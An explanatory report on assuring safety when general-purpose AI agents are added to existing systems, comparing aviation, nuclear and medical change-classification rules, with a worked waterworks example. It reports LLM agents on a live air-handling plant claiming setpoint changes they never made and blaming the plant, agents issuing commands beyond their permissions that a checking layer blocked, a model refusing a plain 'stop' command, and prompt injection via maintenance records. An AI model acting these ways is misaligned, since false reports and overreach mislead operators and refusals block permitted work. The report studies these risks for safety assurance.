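# Assuring safety when general-purpose AI is added to existing systems

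## What a retrofit is and why general-purpose AI makes one hard to assure

A retrofit is a part or function added to a system that is already in use. The existing system is called the host system. When a bus company fits a collision-warning unit to a ten-year-old bus, the unit is the retrofit and the bus is the host system. Regulators of aircraft, power plants and medical equipment have dealt with retrofits for decades and have procedures for them.

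Companies and public bodies are now adding general-purpose AI to existing systems that were designed without it in mind. *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can do a wide range of tasks across many applications, in contrast to narrow AI built for one purpose, such as fault detection. The best-known examples are large language models (LLMs), which produce text in response to text. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, for example by changing records or sending commands. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) reports that general-purpose AI has already reached safety-critical settings, from clinical chat assistants to software that explains a self-driving car's decisions as it drives.

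Assuring such a change means giving good grounds for believing that the changed system is acceptably safe. A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. A safety function is an action that prevents a hazard or brings equipment to a safe state, such as closing a boiler's gas valve when the flame goes out.

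A product's certification basis is the set of rules, each in the version in force on a stated date, that its maker showed it met when a regulator approved it. An airliner type from the 1980s may still fly on a certification basis of mostly 1980s rules. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A hospital might have a safety case for the use of a syringe pump by trained nurses on adult wards, and it would have to extend the argument before moving the pump to a children's ward.

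### Why an approval does not carry over

An approval is a judgement about one design, put to one use, in one setting. If any of these changes, the judgement no longer covers the system. American aviation law applies this principle strictly. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Software is approved only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane that will operate in a specific context. This is because hazards lie in the system's surroundings. Software can cause harm only through the equipment it controls, such as a rudder or a valve, so the possible damage depends on that equipment.

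McDermid and colleagues use the example of a humanoid robot to illustrate that an argument that a system is safe in one setting does very little to show that it is safe in another. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers must limit the force it can apply. If the same robot works in a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

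New parts also bring new hazards. When engineers add a fire-suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, they have to consider what happens if that system fails, as Bloomfield and Rushby note. The same is true of adding AI to operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. Putting AI into such a network "inevitably generates new failure states" for the whole system, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries.

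The history of aircraft accidents suggests that the main danger in a retrofit is that the safety requirements no longer cover all the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. By their account, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step that checks whether the finished system meets its specification and safety requirements. They trace the accidents to an earlier step, in which engineers check that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. A retrofit makes it necessary to repeat that earlier check. The supplier can test the new part against its own specification for years without learning whether the host's old requirements still cover the combined system.

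An owner who adds a part to a system can usually still rely on much of the old safety evidence. For example, a new computer does not weaken a steel tank, so the evidence of the tank's strength still applies. Regulators have their own tests for how much of an approval a change reopens.

### Three kinds of AI retrofit

What matters most about an AI retrofit is what stands between the AI's output and its effect on the world.

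In an advisory retrofit, the AI summarises, diagnoses or recommends, and a person decides what to do about it. This is the mildest arrangement, but people do act on what they read. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, ran LLM agents on a working air-handling plant in South Korea and compared what the agents reported with what they had done. In at least four of 14 live runs, the agents reported changes to the plant's settings that they had never made. In one of those runs, an agent issued no command for over three hours while reporting five changes, and for four of them it also reported confirmed readings. It twice saw that the setting had not changed and attributed the discrepancy to the plant. An operator relying on those reports would have been misled about the state of the equipment, even if the agent had been unable to control it.

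In an interface retrofit, the AI acts through the screens, accounts and commands that the host already provides for people or other software. In Joo and Kim's plant, for example, a programmable logic controller (a standard small industrial computer) kept running the fans, heaters and chiller, and the agent changed only a setpoint, the target value the controller tries to reach. The agent brought the dew point or temperature into the required band in 12 of the 14 runs. Both failed runs began on weekdays, with the chamber still warm from other people's experiments, so they are weak evidence of whether the agent could have done the job.

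In a control-loop retrofit, the AI is part of the cycle that measures a quantity, works out a correction and applies it. There is no time for a person to check each output. Talk2Drive, an open-source project for voice control of a car, comes close to this because a language model interprets the driver's words and picks a script that moves the vehicle. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Talk2Drive using 30 spoken commands with each of four models, all from 2025 or earlier. With GPT-5.2, the average delay from speech to action was 3.1 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers about 86 metres. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the longest delay was 105 seconds. Newer models may well be faster, but a control loop needs a guaranteed maximum delay, which a low average does not provide.

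The boundary between advice and control can be unclear. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a language model receives predicted tank levels from a water-treatment process and proposes how much to drain and for how long. Other software then works out the likely consequences of each proposal. Whether this setup counts as advice or control depends on who or what makes the final decision.

CISA and its partners divide AI more coarsely, into passive AI, which makes recommendations, and active AI, which directly influences control. They advise owners to put recommendations from passive AI through the existing procedure for approving changes, and to be careful with active AI because trouble can escalate before operators notice it. In December 2025 they wrote that LLMs typically work in business networks, where they may use data exported from the plant. Ten months later Joo and Kim published their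 results from a model that changed settings on live equipment.

A separate question is whether the AI performs a safety function or runs equipment that conventional safety functions protect. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC treat these as different cases in their technical report on AI and functional safety (ISO/IEC, 2024). An AI in a process's control loop might leave every emergency cut-off unchanged, while one that only advises operators might take over telling them which alarms to ignore. CISA says LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

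Organisations can also choose not to add AI. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with agencies from four other countries, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. Not adding AI is the option that takes the least work to assure, but it is easy to forget once a purchase is under way.

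### How a general-purpose model differs from a conventional part

A new relief valve for a boiler comes with a data sheet that gives the pressure at which the valve opens and the tolerance on that figure. No one can write the equivalent for a general-purpose model. Its developers do not know where customers will use it, so they cannot describe the environment, list the hazards or set the safety requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that this work falls to whoever builds the application. The later steps of specifying the model's behaviour and verifying it are also hard, because nobody understands well enough how a trained model works in a particular instance.

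Part of what would belong on the data sheet is text that the integrator writes. Joo and Kim tested four models on nine tasks of reading and diagnosing their plant, each with a tempting wrong answer. Giving the models a written description of the plant, about 45,000 characters long, raised the share of trials that avoided the wrong answer from 60% to 80%. Shuffling the description's sentences without changing any facts lowered the models' average task score from 0.78 to 0.69. For assurance purposes, the added part is therefore the model together with its instructions and reference text, and a change to any of them is a change to the part.

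A language model also takes a different kind of input from a conventional controller. The controller takes numbers within known ranges and can reject the rest, while the model takes any text, including text that carries instructions, which makes prompt injection attacks possible. Strange input can also arise without an attacker. In tests by Feakins and colleagues, a speech recogniser turned a driver's English sentence about leaving easily after an event into Welsh. The model still issued a driving action, which happened to be the expected one, but no part of the system had registered a fault.

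LLMs can also give different responses to the same input, because engineers usually build some randomness into them, as CISA and its partners explain. On one diagnosis task, Joo and Kim gave the largest of their four models the same plant data five times, and it avoided the tempting error three times. One successful test is therefore weak evidence that the next run will succeed. Responses vary even more between models. When told "Stop here please" in Feakins and colleagues' car test, three of the models chose to stop, but the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, replied that it could not assist with the request. The researchers present this as proof that such a failure can happen and don't claim to know how often it does.

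A conventional part is limited by its wiring and mechanics, while an agent can do whatever is allowed by the accounts, passwords and permissions its owner gives it. Joo and Kim allowed their agents to change one setpoint per run and placed a fixed layer of checking software in front of the controller. This layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen named a setpoint outside the agent's permission, nine would have exceeded a limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The agents had to discover their limits from the refusals, so the figure doesn't measure disobedience, but it does show what a general-purpose agent does with open access. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own documentation recommends adjusting together with one of the permitted settings. The agents were following connections that a knowledgeable engineer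 would also see, and without the layer those commands would have gone to the equipment.

Some integrators write the limits into the prompt instead of withholding permissions. In *Neuro-Agentic Control*, for example, the prompt lists the permitted actuators and the prohibited actions. Such limits work only as long as the model follows them, whereas withholding a permission blocks the action even if the model attempts it.

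Finally, a company that builds on a closed model controls neither its training data nor its training, as Feakins and colleagues stress. The supplier can also change or replace the model after the system's owner has finished testing it.

Human operators share most of these properties. They have no specification, take instructions in ordinary language, vary from day to day, and can do whatever their login permits. This suggests that an agent is more like a new member of staff than a new valve. But the people who approved the host system knew that humans would run it, and the regulator looked at the operators' training, the staffing levels and the layout of the control room. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many critical systems rely on trained operators and that engineers never intended these systems for the untrained public. An agent that takes over an operator's login gains the operator's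 powers, but the reasons for trusting a person with them don't apply to it.

### Upstream and downstream safety

Companies that develop AI models test them for safety, and buyers may reasonably ask why that is not enough. McDermid and colleagues answer by distinguishing two kinds of work that have the same name.

Upstream safety concerns the model itself, apart from any particular use. Its practitioners ask whether the model could escape human control, or help someone make a biological weapon or mount a cyber-attack. They run standard tests and use red teaming, in which experts try to provoke bad behaviour. When they find a problem, they retrain the model or add filters around it.

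Downstream safety, the older discipline, dates from about 1950 and concerns a system in its context of use. Its practitioners start from a hazard and work back through the failures that could cause it, down to a sticking valve or a broken resistor. They control the risk mainly by designing the whole system so that no single failure leads to harm, for example by providing a backup of a different type.

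Upstream and downstream work also differ in what counts as a good result. A downstream target might be one unsafe failure in a million hours or operations. When McDermid and colleagues wrote, upstream tests were finding that attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions succeeded tens of percent of the time. They argue that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on where the model is used and what surrounds it, which upstream frameworks largely leave out. For example, a model that anyone can talk into writing rude text may still be adequate for sorting maintenance records.

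Approving a model once for all uses would spare each customer the work, but it would mean considering more uses than anyone can list. Car makers have tried something similar with ordinary components. Their functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, allows engineers to analyse a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the three authors advised on such an analysis for an electric motor. The team had to consider every arrangement, such as a motor on each wheel, a single motor on the rear axle, or one at the back and two in front. They found this harder than analysing an actual design, even though a motor has only a handful of plausible uses.

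Upstream work is still useful downstream because it identifies general ways in which models go wrong, such as distributional shift, where conditions differ from those in the training data. An engineer can turn these into concrete questions. For a self-driving car trained in France, McDermid and colleagues would ask whether German road signs differ in ways that could put it on an unsafe path. They describe how to do this systematically as a research problem. In the meantime, the organisation that adds the AI has to do it. But Coldicutt and colleagues concluded from a review of 333 sources that buyers of AI tools often lack the information for a meaningful risk assessment, because suppliers disclose so little about how they made the tools.

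### The waterworks example

An invented example, with illustrative figures, makes the later steps concrete. A waterworks supplies a town with drinking water. Its control system dates from the 1990s and includes a controller that adds chlorine to the water to kill germs. The company that runs the works adds an agent built on a general-purpose model from an outside supplier.

In variant A, the agent reads alarms from the control system and drafts work orders in the maintenance software. A draft might propose that a technician inspect a pump whose vibration alarm has gone off three times in a week. This is close to a purely advisory retrofit because no repair happens until a person acts on the draft, although the agent needs an account in the maintenance software.

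In variant B, the agent does all of this and also changes the setpoints for the chlorine dose 50 times a day. The old controller still drives the dosing pump towards whatever setpoint it receives, so variant B is an interface retrofit. The agent makes 18,250 changes a year. If one in a thousand were wrong, the works would receive about 18 wrong setpoints in that time.

The rate is modest by research standards. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) simulated a controller that could adjust chlorine every five minutes, or 288 times a day, while weighing the risk of infection against limits on chlorine and its cost. Something like variant A is already on its way to market. The supplier Xylem is developing agents to support water operators' decisions, according to Water Online's *Xylem Vue Is Developing AI Agents To Improve Decision-Making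 And Data Governance*. The industry has not yet settled how far to rely on such agents. A guidebook due in January 2027 will cover where agents have worked in the water sector and where to avoid them, according to Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook*.

Both variants could run on the same model and so have identical upstream test results from the supplier, but their hazards are very different. A bad draft in variant A may waste a technician's morning or, worse, leave a failing pump off the list. A bad setpoint in variant B can send water to the town with too little chlorine to make it safe, or with too much. The company turns variant A into variant B by granting one extra permission, to write to the control system.

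## Classify the change: aircraft and nuclear plants

The waterworks company can move from variant A to variant B in a few minutes by granting an agent one more permission. Deciding how much of the old approval that change reopens takes longer and has to come first, because it determines how much work follows. If the company calls the change small, nobody will examine it closely.

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have written tests for this decision. The tests predate general-purpose AI and don't apply to waterworks, but engineers have used them on retrofits for decades, and investigators have documented the failures in detail.

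### The changed product rule, step by step

A type certificate is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) approval of an aircraft design. A company that wants to change the design must follow the changed product rule, the usual name for two sections of federal regulations, 14 CFR 21.19 and 21.101. The FAA gave the rule its modern form in 2000. By then, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, makers were producing fewer completely new designs and more old designs with many changes, and the agency wanted the latest safety standards to apply to the changed designs.

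The company first classifies the change as minor or major. *Changes to Type Certificates*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major. The FAA can approve a minor change before it sees any data. For a major change, the company must supply the data, show that the change complies with the rules and sign a statement saying so.

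The next decision is whether a major change is substantial. A change is substantial if the FAA would need "a substantially complete investigation of compliance", meaning little of the old evidence still applies. The company must then apply for a new type certificate, and the whole aircraft must meet current rules. Examples in the FAA's guidance, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), include going from four engines to two and from an all-metal airplane to an all-composite one.

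If the change is not substantial, the FAA decides whether it is significant. Two tests make a change significant automatically:

- The aircraft does not keep its general configuration or its principles of construction. Turning a passenger airplane into a freighter with a large cargo door changes the configuration, and replacing a metal fuselage with a composite one changes the construction.
- The assumptions used for certification are no longer valid. Examples are pressurising a cabin that had no pressurisation and reducing the number of pilots the aircraft needs.

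The FAA also has to consider earlier changes, so a company cannot keep a large change from being classed as significant by splitting it into small steps. For large airplanes, the guidance treats an increase of more than 10% in maximum take-off weight as significant. Suppose a company adds 9% and later another 10%, without bringing the affected areas up to newer rules in between. The FAA would judge the second step as an increase of about 19%.

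A change classified as significant, and every area it affects, must meet the rules in force on the date of the application. If the change is classified as not significant, the company may use older rules, going back as far as those in the original certificate. Even when a change is significant, an area can stay on older rules if the change does not affect it, if the newer rule would add little safety, or if compliance would be impractical. If a design feature is so novel that no adequate rule exists, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

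### Changes by outside firms

The holder of a type certificate can amend it. Anyone else who wants to make a major change applies for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a specific change to a specific type of aircraft. The changed product rule covers both routes.

Outside firms have made large changes this way. One added a second engine to the Bell 206L4 helicopter and another removed one of the Bell 212's two engines, according to the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024), a mostly industry panel that the FAA convened to review the rule. A third raised the power of the Grumman AA-5A, a light airplane, by 73% without otherwise changing the airframe.

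This route is weak because the outside firm did not do the original safety analysis and may never see it. For many aircraft, little such analysis may exist. Brian Richardet, who voted on the committee's report for Textron Aviation, wrote on his ballot that most products had no proper functional hazard assessment until 2012 or later. Such an assessment lists the ways each function can fail and how bad each failure would be. The entertainment system on Swissair flight 111, which crashed in 1998, was installed under a supplemental type certificate.

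Likewise, the firm that adds an AI agent to an existing system usually did not build that system, and the firm that trained the model has usually seen neither the system nor its safety analysis.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 received its type certificate in 1967. Over the following decades, the company stretched the plane, gave it new engines and rebuilt its cockpit, amending the certificate each time. The FAA approved the 737 MAX through another amendment in 2017. It classified the MAX as a significant change but not a substantial one, so the affected areas had to meet modern rules, with exceptions. One exception let the MAX keep an older standard for alerting the crew to faults, on the grounds that meeting the modern one was impractical.

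The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose easier to raise at steep nose-up angles. Boeing countered this by adding software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The Technical Advisory Board (2022), an expert team that evaluated the redesigned software for the FAA, explains that MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with the earlier 737s that pilots already knew.

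In the first design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It acted only at high speed and only when two kinds of sensor indicated an extreme manoeuvre. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the aircraft also needed help at low speed. The company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped one of the two kinds of sensor.

Boeing had already assessed the hazard of an unwanted activation. Its engineers judged that the larger movement at low speed did not make the hazard worse, and the company did not send the FAA any certification document describing the change. The US transportation department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not.

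MCAS now depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the nose that measures the angle of the oncoming air. The aircraft had two, but MCAS read only one on any flight. If that vane wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots corrected this with the trim switches, the software reset and pushed the nose down again. The single sensor and the repeated commands are the first two safety issues in the FAA (2021) review.

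On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement within seconds and follow an existing procedure to stop it. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation board (NTSB), examined this assumption. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the failed sensor that caused it. In the real flights, the failed sensor also set off a stall warning and several other alerts. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the pilots had faced several alarms at once and had not responded as the MAX's certification assumed.

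The regulator was poorly placed to catch these problems. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked and had only "limited involvement" in checking it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the FAA, and the panel found that some of them faced undue pressure. It also found that Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019).

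Calling the MAX a substantial change would have brought more of the aircraft under review, but the FAA had already found the change significant, and that finding did not prevent the MCAS crashes. The more direct failure was that nobody repeated the hazard assessment from the start after the software was given more authority. An agent's authority can also grow after engineers finish their analysis, one permission at a time.

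The FAA still approves new versions of the 737 by amending its type certificate. In August 2026, it approved the MAX-7 after almost a decade of review, having first required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the engine anti-ice system (FAA, 2026).

### The proposed revisions

After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to re-examine how it classifies changes. The rulemaking committee, which can only advise, delivered 14 recommendations in December 2024 and 28 more in July 2026. Its 23 voting members come from manufacturers, suppliers and trade associations, including Boeing and Airbus, and officials took part as observers. As of August 2026, the wording of the rule had not changed.

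The 2024 report deals mainly with the line between significant and substantial changes. Companies have usually compared a proposed change with the most recent approved version of the aircraft. A working group of the FAA and foreign authorities wants them to compare it with a "reference type design", which would be the original aircraft or a later version for which the maker has shown that the whole product complies. Small changes made over decades would then be counted together.

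The committee generally opposed this idea but drafted rules for it anyway. A change would count as substantial if it met at least three criteria. For airplanes, the thresholds include a change of more than 20% in fuselage circumference, 30% in wing area or 45% in thrust or weight. The committee also proposed exemptions for safety improvements, for aircraft with special uses such as firefighting, and for any application filed in the first five years. It acknowledged that many approved products are already near or past the proposed limit. Without the exemptions, their makers would need new certificates for further changes.

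In 2024 the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee proposed that only a change affecting an aircraft's "key operational and design characteristics" could be significant. The authorities' working group objected in August 2025 that this was complex and imprecise, and would probably change the number of significant findings, for example by lowering it. Read literally, the wording required a change to affect both operation and design. The committee accepted the point, and its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) merges the two into a single list of "product key characteristics". A change to any of them now qualifies for assessment.

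The authorities and the committee also still disagree about changes that touch an area where regulators have tightened the standard since the original approval. The authorities argue that such a change could be significant for that reason alone, because the old assumptions may no longer be valid. The committee wants the rule to exclude this argument. It says that no past change became significant in this way, that different authorities would apply the idea inconsistently, and that the cost could discourage owners from fitting safety improvements to old aircraft. In exchange, it would let the FAA impose a newer standard wherever the older one is inadequate, however the change is classified.

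It is hard to predict whether the proposals would lower the number of significant findings. If the committee is right about past practice, excluding later standards would not reduce the number below today's level, but it would keep the number lower than the authorities want. In the committee's revised examples, a new lubrication system for a helicopter gearbox drops from significant to not significant, while converting a piloted helicopter to an optionally piloted one joins the significant list. Installing an autopilot in a large airplane appears on both lists, depending on how much else it changes.

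The proposal on affected areas may be the most useful for AI retrofits. The company would classify every part and function of the aircraft as directly changed, indirectly affected, undetermined or unaffected. It would have to investigate everything in the undetermined group and treat anything it could not clear as affected. For example, if a company fits a new wing, the fuselage structure that holds the wing is indirectly affected because its loads change. The rear fuselage is undetermined until strain measurements show whether its loads have changed too.

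For computer networks, the affected area would be whatever an attacker could reach through the change. If a company adds a wireless access point, the assessment would cover every flight-critical component that shares a data connection with it. For a new cockpit alert, it would cover the other alerts and the pilots' workload in an emergency. Assessing these together addresses the gap in the MAX assessment, where Boeing considered the stabiliser movement apart from the warnings that would accompany it.

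### Garmin Autoland

Garmin, an avionics maker, sells a system called Autoland that lands a small aircraft when the pilot cannot. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport based on the weather, fuel and runway length. It announces the emergency by radio, lands the aircraft and stops the engines. A pilot can switch it off at any time. The first approvals, in 2020, were for newly built aircraft. Garmin later won approval to fit the system to Beechcraft King Airs already in service.

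Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025. A King Air 200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

Autoland is much easier to assure than a general-purpose agent, although it controls the whole aircraft. It performs one task, and its designers could specify in advance what it should do at each stage and test whether it does so. It also normally takes over only when no pilot can fly the aircraft, so even an imperfect system would make a safe landing more likely.

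In its 2026 examples for small airplanes, the committee classifies ordinary autoland as significant but emergency autoland as "not significant". The lower classification depends on the assumption that the pilot is incapacitated and that nobody will use the system in normal or abnormal conditions. In the first real emergency, according to the aircraft's operator, both pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained capable of flying, but they chose to leave Autoland engaged because conditions were difficult. That may well have been the safest decision, but it means that pilots had already used the system outside the assumption seven months before the committee based a classification on it.

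### The eight questions for a nuclear plant

An American nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and works through the accidents it must withstand. The operator changes the plant constantly, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not review every new pump. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator may make a change without prior approval if it leaves the technical specifications in the licence alone and the answer to all eight of the following questions is no. In plain words, would the change:

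1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report already covers?
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction?
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident that the report covers?
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction?
5. make possible an accident of a different type from any in the report?
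6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the report?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding?
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses in its safety analysis?

A single yes means that the operator must apply for a licence amendment before making the change. Under industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, "minimal" means an increase of up to 10% in the frequency of an accident, or up to a doubling of the likelihood of a malfunction.

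The questions took this form in 1999. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole, with final rules due within 18 months, so an operator needs to check the text in force on the day it makes a change.

The FAA's automatic tests measure how far a product has moved from its old design and assumptions, whereas the NRC's questions concern how a change affects an existing list of accidents. A physically tiny change can fail the NRC's test, so the test suits software better than the FAA's does. But the operator needs a good safety analysis to compare the change against. The operator also answers the questions itself, and NRC inspectors check only a sample of the answers.

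### San Onofre

The San Onofre plant in California shows how the eight questions can fail. In a steam generator, hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them. Between 2009 and 2011, the plant's operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators in both of its working reactors with new ones from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, made of a different alloy and held by different supports. The operator sought licence amendments for a few related items and made the rest of the change under 10 CFR 50.59.

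On January 31, 2012, a tube in Unit 3 began to leak after less than a year of operation. The operator shut the reactor down and found that tubes had been rubbing against each other. Eight of them later failed pressure tests. Steam was flowing past the tubes faster than Mitsubishi's computer model had predicted, which made them vibrate in a direction that the supports did not restrain. Neither reactor ran again, and in June 2013 the operator announced it would close the plant permanently.

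The eight questions did cover this danger. A burst steam generator tube is a standard accident in a plant's safety analysis report, and the tube walls are part of the barrier that holds in radioactive water. The operator answered no to the question about accident frequency because the vibration model was wrong, and with an accurate model it would have had to answer yes.

It is less clear that prior approval would have saved the plant, because NRC reviewers might have accepted the same calculation unless they had run one of their own. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that inspectors who looked at the operator's evaluation in 2009 had missed a chance to question it. After the leak, NRC inspectors asked whether the operator had departed from the evaluation methods in its safety report. Such a departure would have required an amendment whatever the vibration model predicted.

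At both Boeing and San Onofre, the organisation that wanted the change also judged how large it was, relying on a prediction that nobody had tested under realistic conditions. Buyers of AI are tempted to do the same when a supplier's benchmark score is the only figure they have.

### Both tests on the waterworks agent

Regulators have given some direction on AI. In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA chose to work within its existing approval system and separated AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. EASA, its European counterpart, has published more detailed guidance on machine learning. Also in 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Canada and Britain advised developers to consider both how much harm a failure could do and how much autonomy the AI has. This guidance doesn't settle how to class a particular retrofit, so the waterworks company would have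 to reason from the older tests.

Under the aviation rule, variant B is a major change, because it affects how the works operates. It is not substantial, because the tanks, pumps and pipes are the same and nearly all the evidence about them still applies. It also passes the first automatic test, since the layout and construction have not changed.

The test on assumptions is harder to apply. The engineers of the 1990s assumed that a trained person would choose the chlorine setpoint. Under the committee's proposed definition, an assumption fails when a change creates or alters hazards so much that the original way of showing compliance no longer works. Nobody can test a language model the way those engineers tested a controller, which suggests that the change is significant. The committee's aircraft examples support this, because they count both voice-activated controls and a smaller minimum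 crew as significant. But the company could reply that the agent is only a new user of an existing screen. The committee generally does not count routine software updates as significant if they leave the human interface alone and need no new methods of verification. The agent does need new methods of verification, so the company's argument ought to fail, though a reviewer would have to insist on that condition.

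The affected area is everything the agent's account can access, plus everything that can supply text to the agent. In variant B that includes the maintenance records, because a technician's note could influence the chlorine dose. The records and the dose had no connection in the 1990s design.

The nuclear questions give a firmer result overall, although several have no clear answer. The table is filled in as if the works had a safety analysis report that covers underdosing and overdosing.

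| Question | Answer for variant B |
|---|---|
| More frequent known accident? | Yes, on the example's figures. If operators made two changes a day with the same error rate of one in a thousand, they would enter about 0.7 wrong setpoints a year. The agent enters about 18. |
| More likely malfunction? | Unclear. The controller works perfectly while it follows a wrong setpoint, so the answer depends on whether that counts as a malfunction. |
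| Worse consequences of a known accident? | No, if the alarms and shut-offs stay the same and people still respond to them. |
| Worse consequences of a malfunction? | Unclear. If operators stop watching the dose, a faulty chlorine sensor could go unnoticed for longer. |
| New type of accident? | Yes. Text in a maintenance record could change the dose through prompt injection. |
| Malfunction with a new result? | Unclear. One model error could set a wrong dose and also leave the failing pump off the repair list. |
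| Barrier limit exceeded or altered? | No, if the old controller has a fixed limit on the dose and the agent cannot change it. |
| Departure from the old method of evaluation? | Unclear. The old analysis has no method for judging a language model, so there may be nothing to depart from. |

The nuclear rule requires approval if any answer is yes, so the company would need approval before it switched variant B on. A hard limit on the setpoint might change the answer on frequency, because it would stop the worst errors. It would not change the answer on prompt injection, because if the limit were too wide, an attacker could still choose a harmful dose within it.

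The frequency answer also depends on an invented error rate, and a real company would struggle to find the true one. Nuclear operators had a similar problem with ordinary digital equipment, because its software failures are hard to count. Since 2018, NRC guidance has let them argue that a failure is sufficiently unlikely using three kinds of evidence: the design's features, the quality of the development process and operating experience. The waterworks company could offer design evidence by pointing to the limits around the agent, but it cannot inspect how the supplier developed the model. Its operating experience applies to only one version of the model, and the supplier may replace that version without the company proposing a change, which would leave neither test with anything to classify.

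## Classify the change: devices, machinery, railways, plants and AI law

The FAA and the NRC do not regulate most of the systems that companies are now connecting to AI. Hospitals, railways, factories and chemical plants are subject to other tests for whether a change requires reassessment, and the European Union has added one specifically for AI. These tests differ mainly in how large the change must be and who does the reassessment.

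| Rule | What triggers a new assessment | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices, 21 CFR 807.81 | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | The manufacturer | A new submission to the regulator before sale |
| EU railways, Regulation 402/2013 | A change that affects safety and is significant on six criteria | The company proposing the change | A full risk assessment, checked by an independent body |
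| EU machinery, Regulation 2023/1230 | An unplanned change that adds risk and needs certain new protection | Whoever makes the change | The modifier takes on the manufacturer's duties |
| US process plants, 29 CFR 1910.119 | Any change except a replacement in kind | The employer | A written review and authorisation before the change |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change to a high-risk system that affects compliance or purpose, or a new purpose that makes a system high-risk | Whoever makes the change, under the eye of national authorities | The modifier becomes the provider and must show conformity |
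| Ordinary business software | No general legal trigger | The owner | Whatever the owner's change control demands |

In every row, the organisation that wants the change is the first to judge its size, as Boeing and the operator of San Onofre were. The process-plant rule covers nearly every change but lets the company approve it internally. The device and railway rules involve outsiders only after the company has classed its own change as large.

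### Medical devices

Most moderate-risk devices reach the American market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. The maker needs a new submission for any change that meets the test in the table, even if the change is intended as an improvement.

The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes breaks the test into steps. Suppose the maker of a bedside monitor adds a language model that summarises the night's alarms for the nurses. The maker could skip the submission if the change only strengthened cybersecurity or only returned the monitor to its cleared specification, but it does neither. The maker must then submit if the change does any of the following:

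- creates or alters a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not effectively control
- calls for a new or altered safeguard against significant harm
- could significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use.

One assessor would call for a submission because a summary could leave out a dangerous heart rhythm. Another could reply that the cleared device already controls the risk because the monitor still sounds every alarm. The alarms control the risk only if nurses keep responding to them instead of waiting for the summary, and the maker would need evidence from real wards to show this.

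A maker that decides against a submission keeps a record of its reasons. Makers that expect frequent updates can ask the FDA to approve a plan for those updates in advance. If a hospital or software firm significantly changes the performance, safety specifications or intended use of someone else's device, the FDA regards that organisation as a remanufacturer, with duties of its own.

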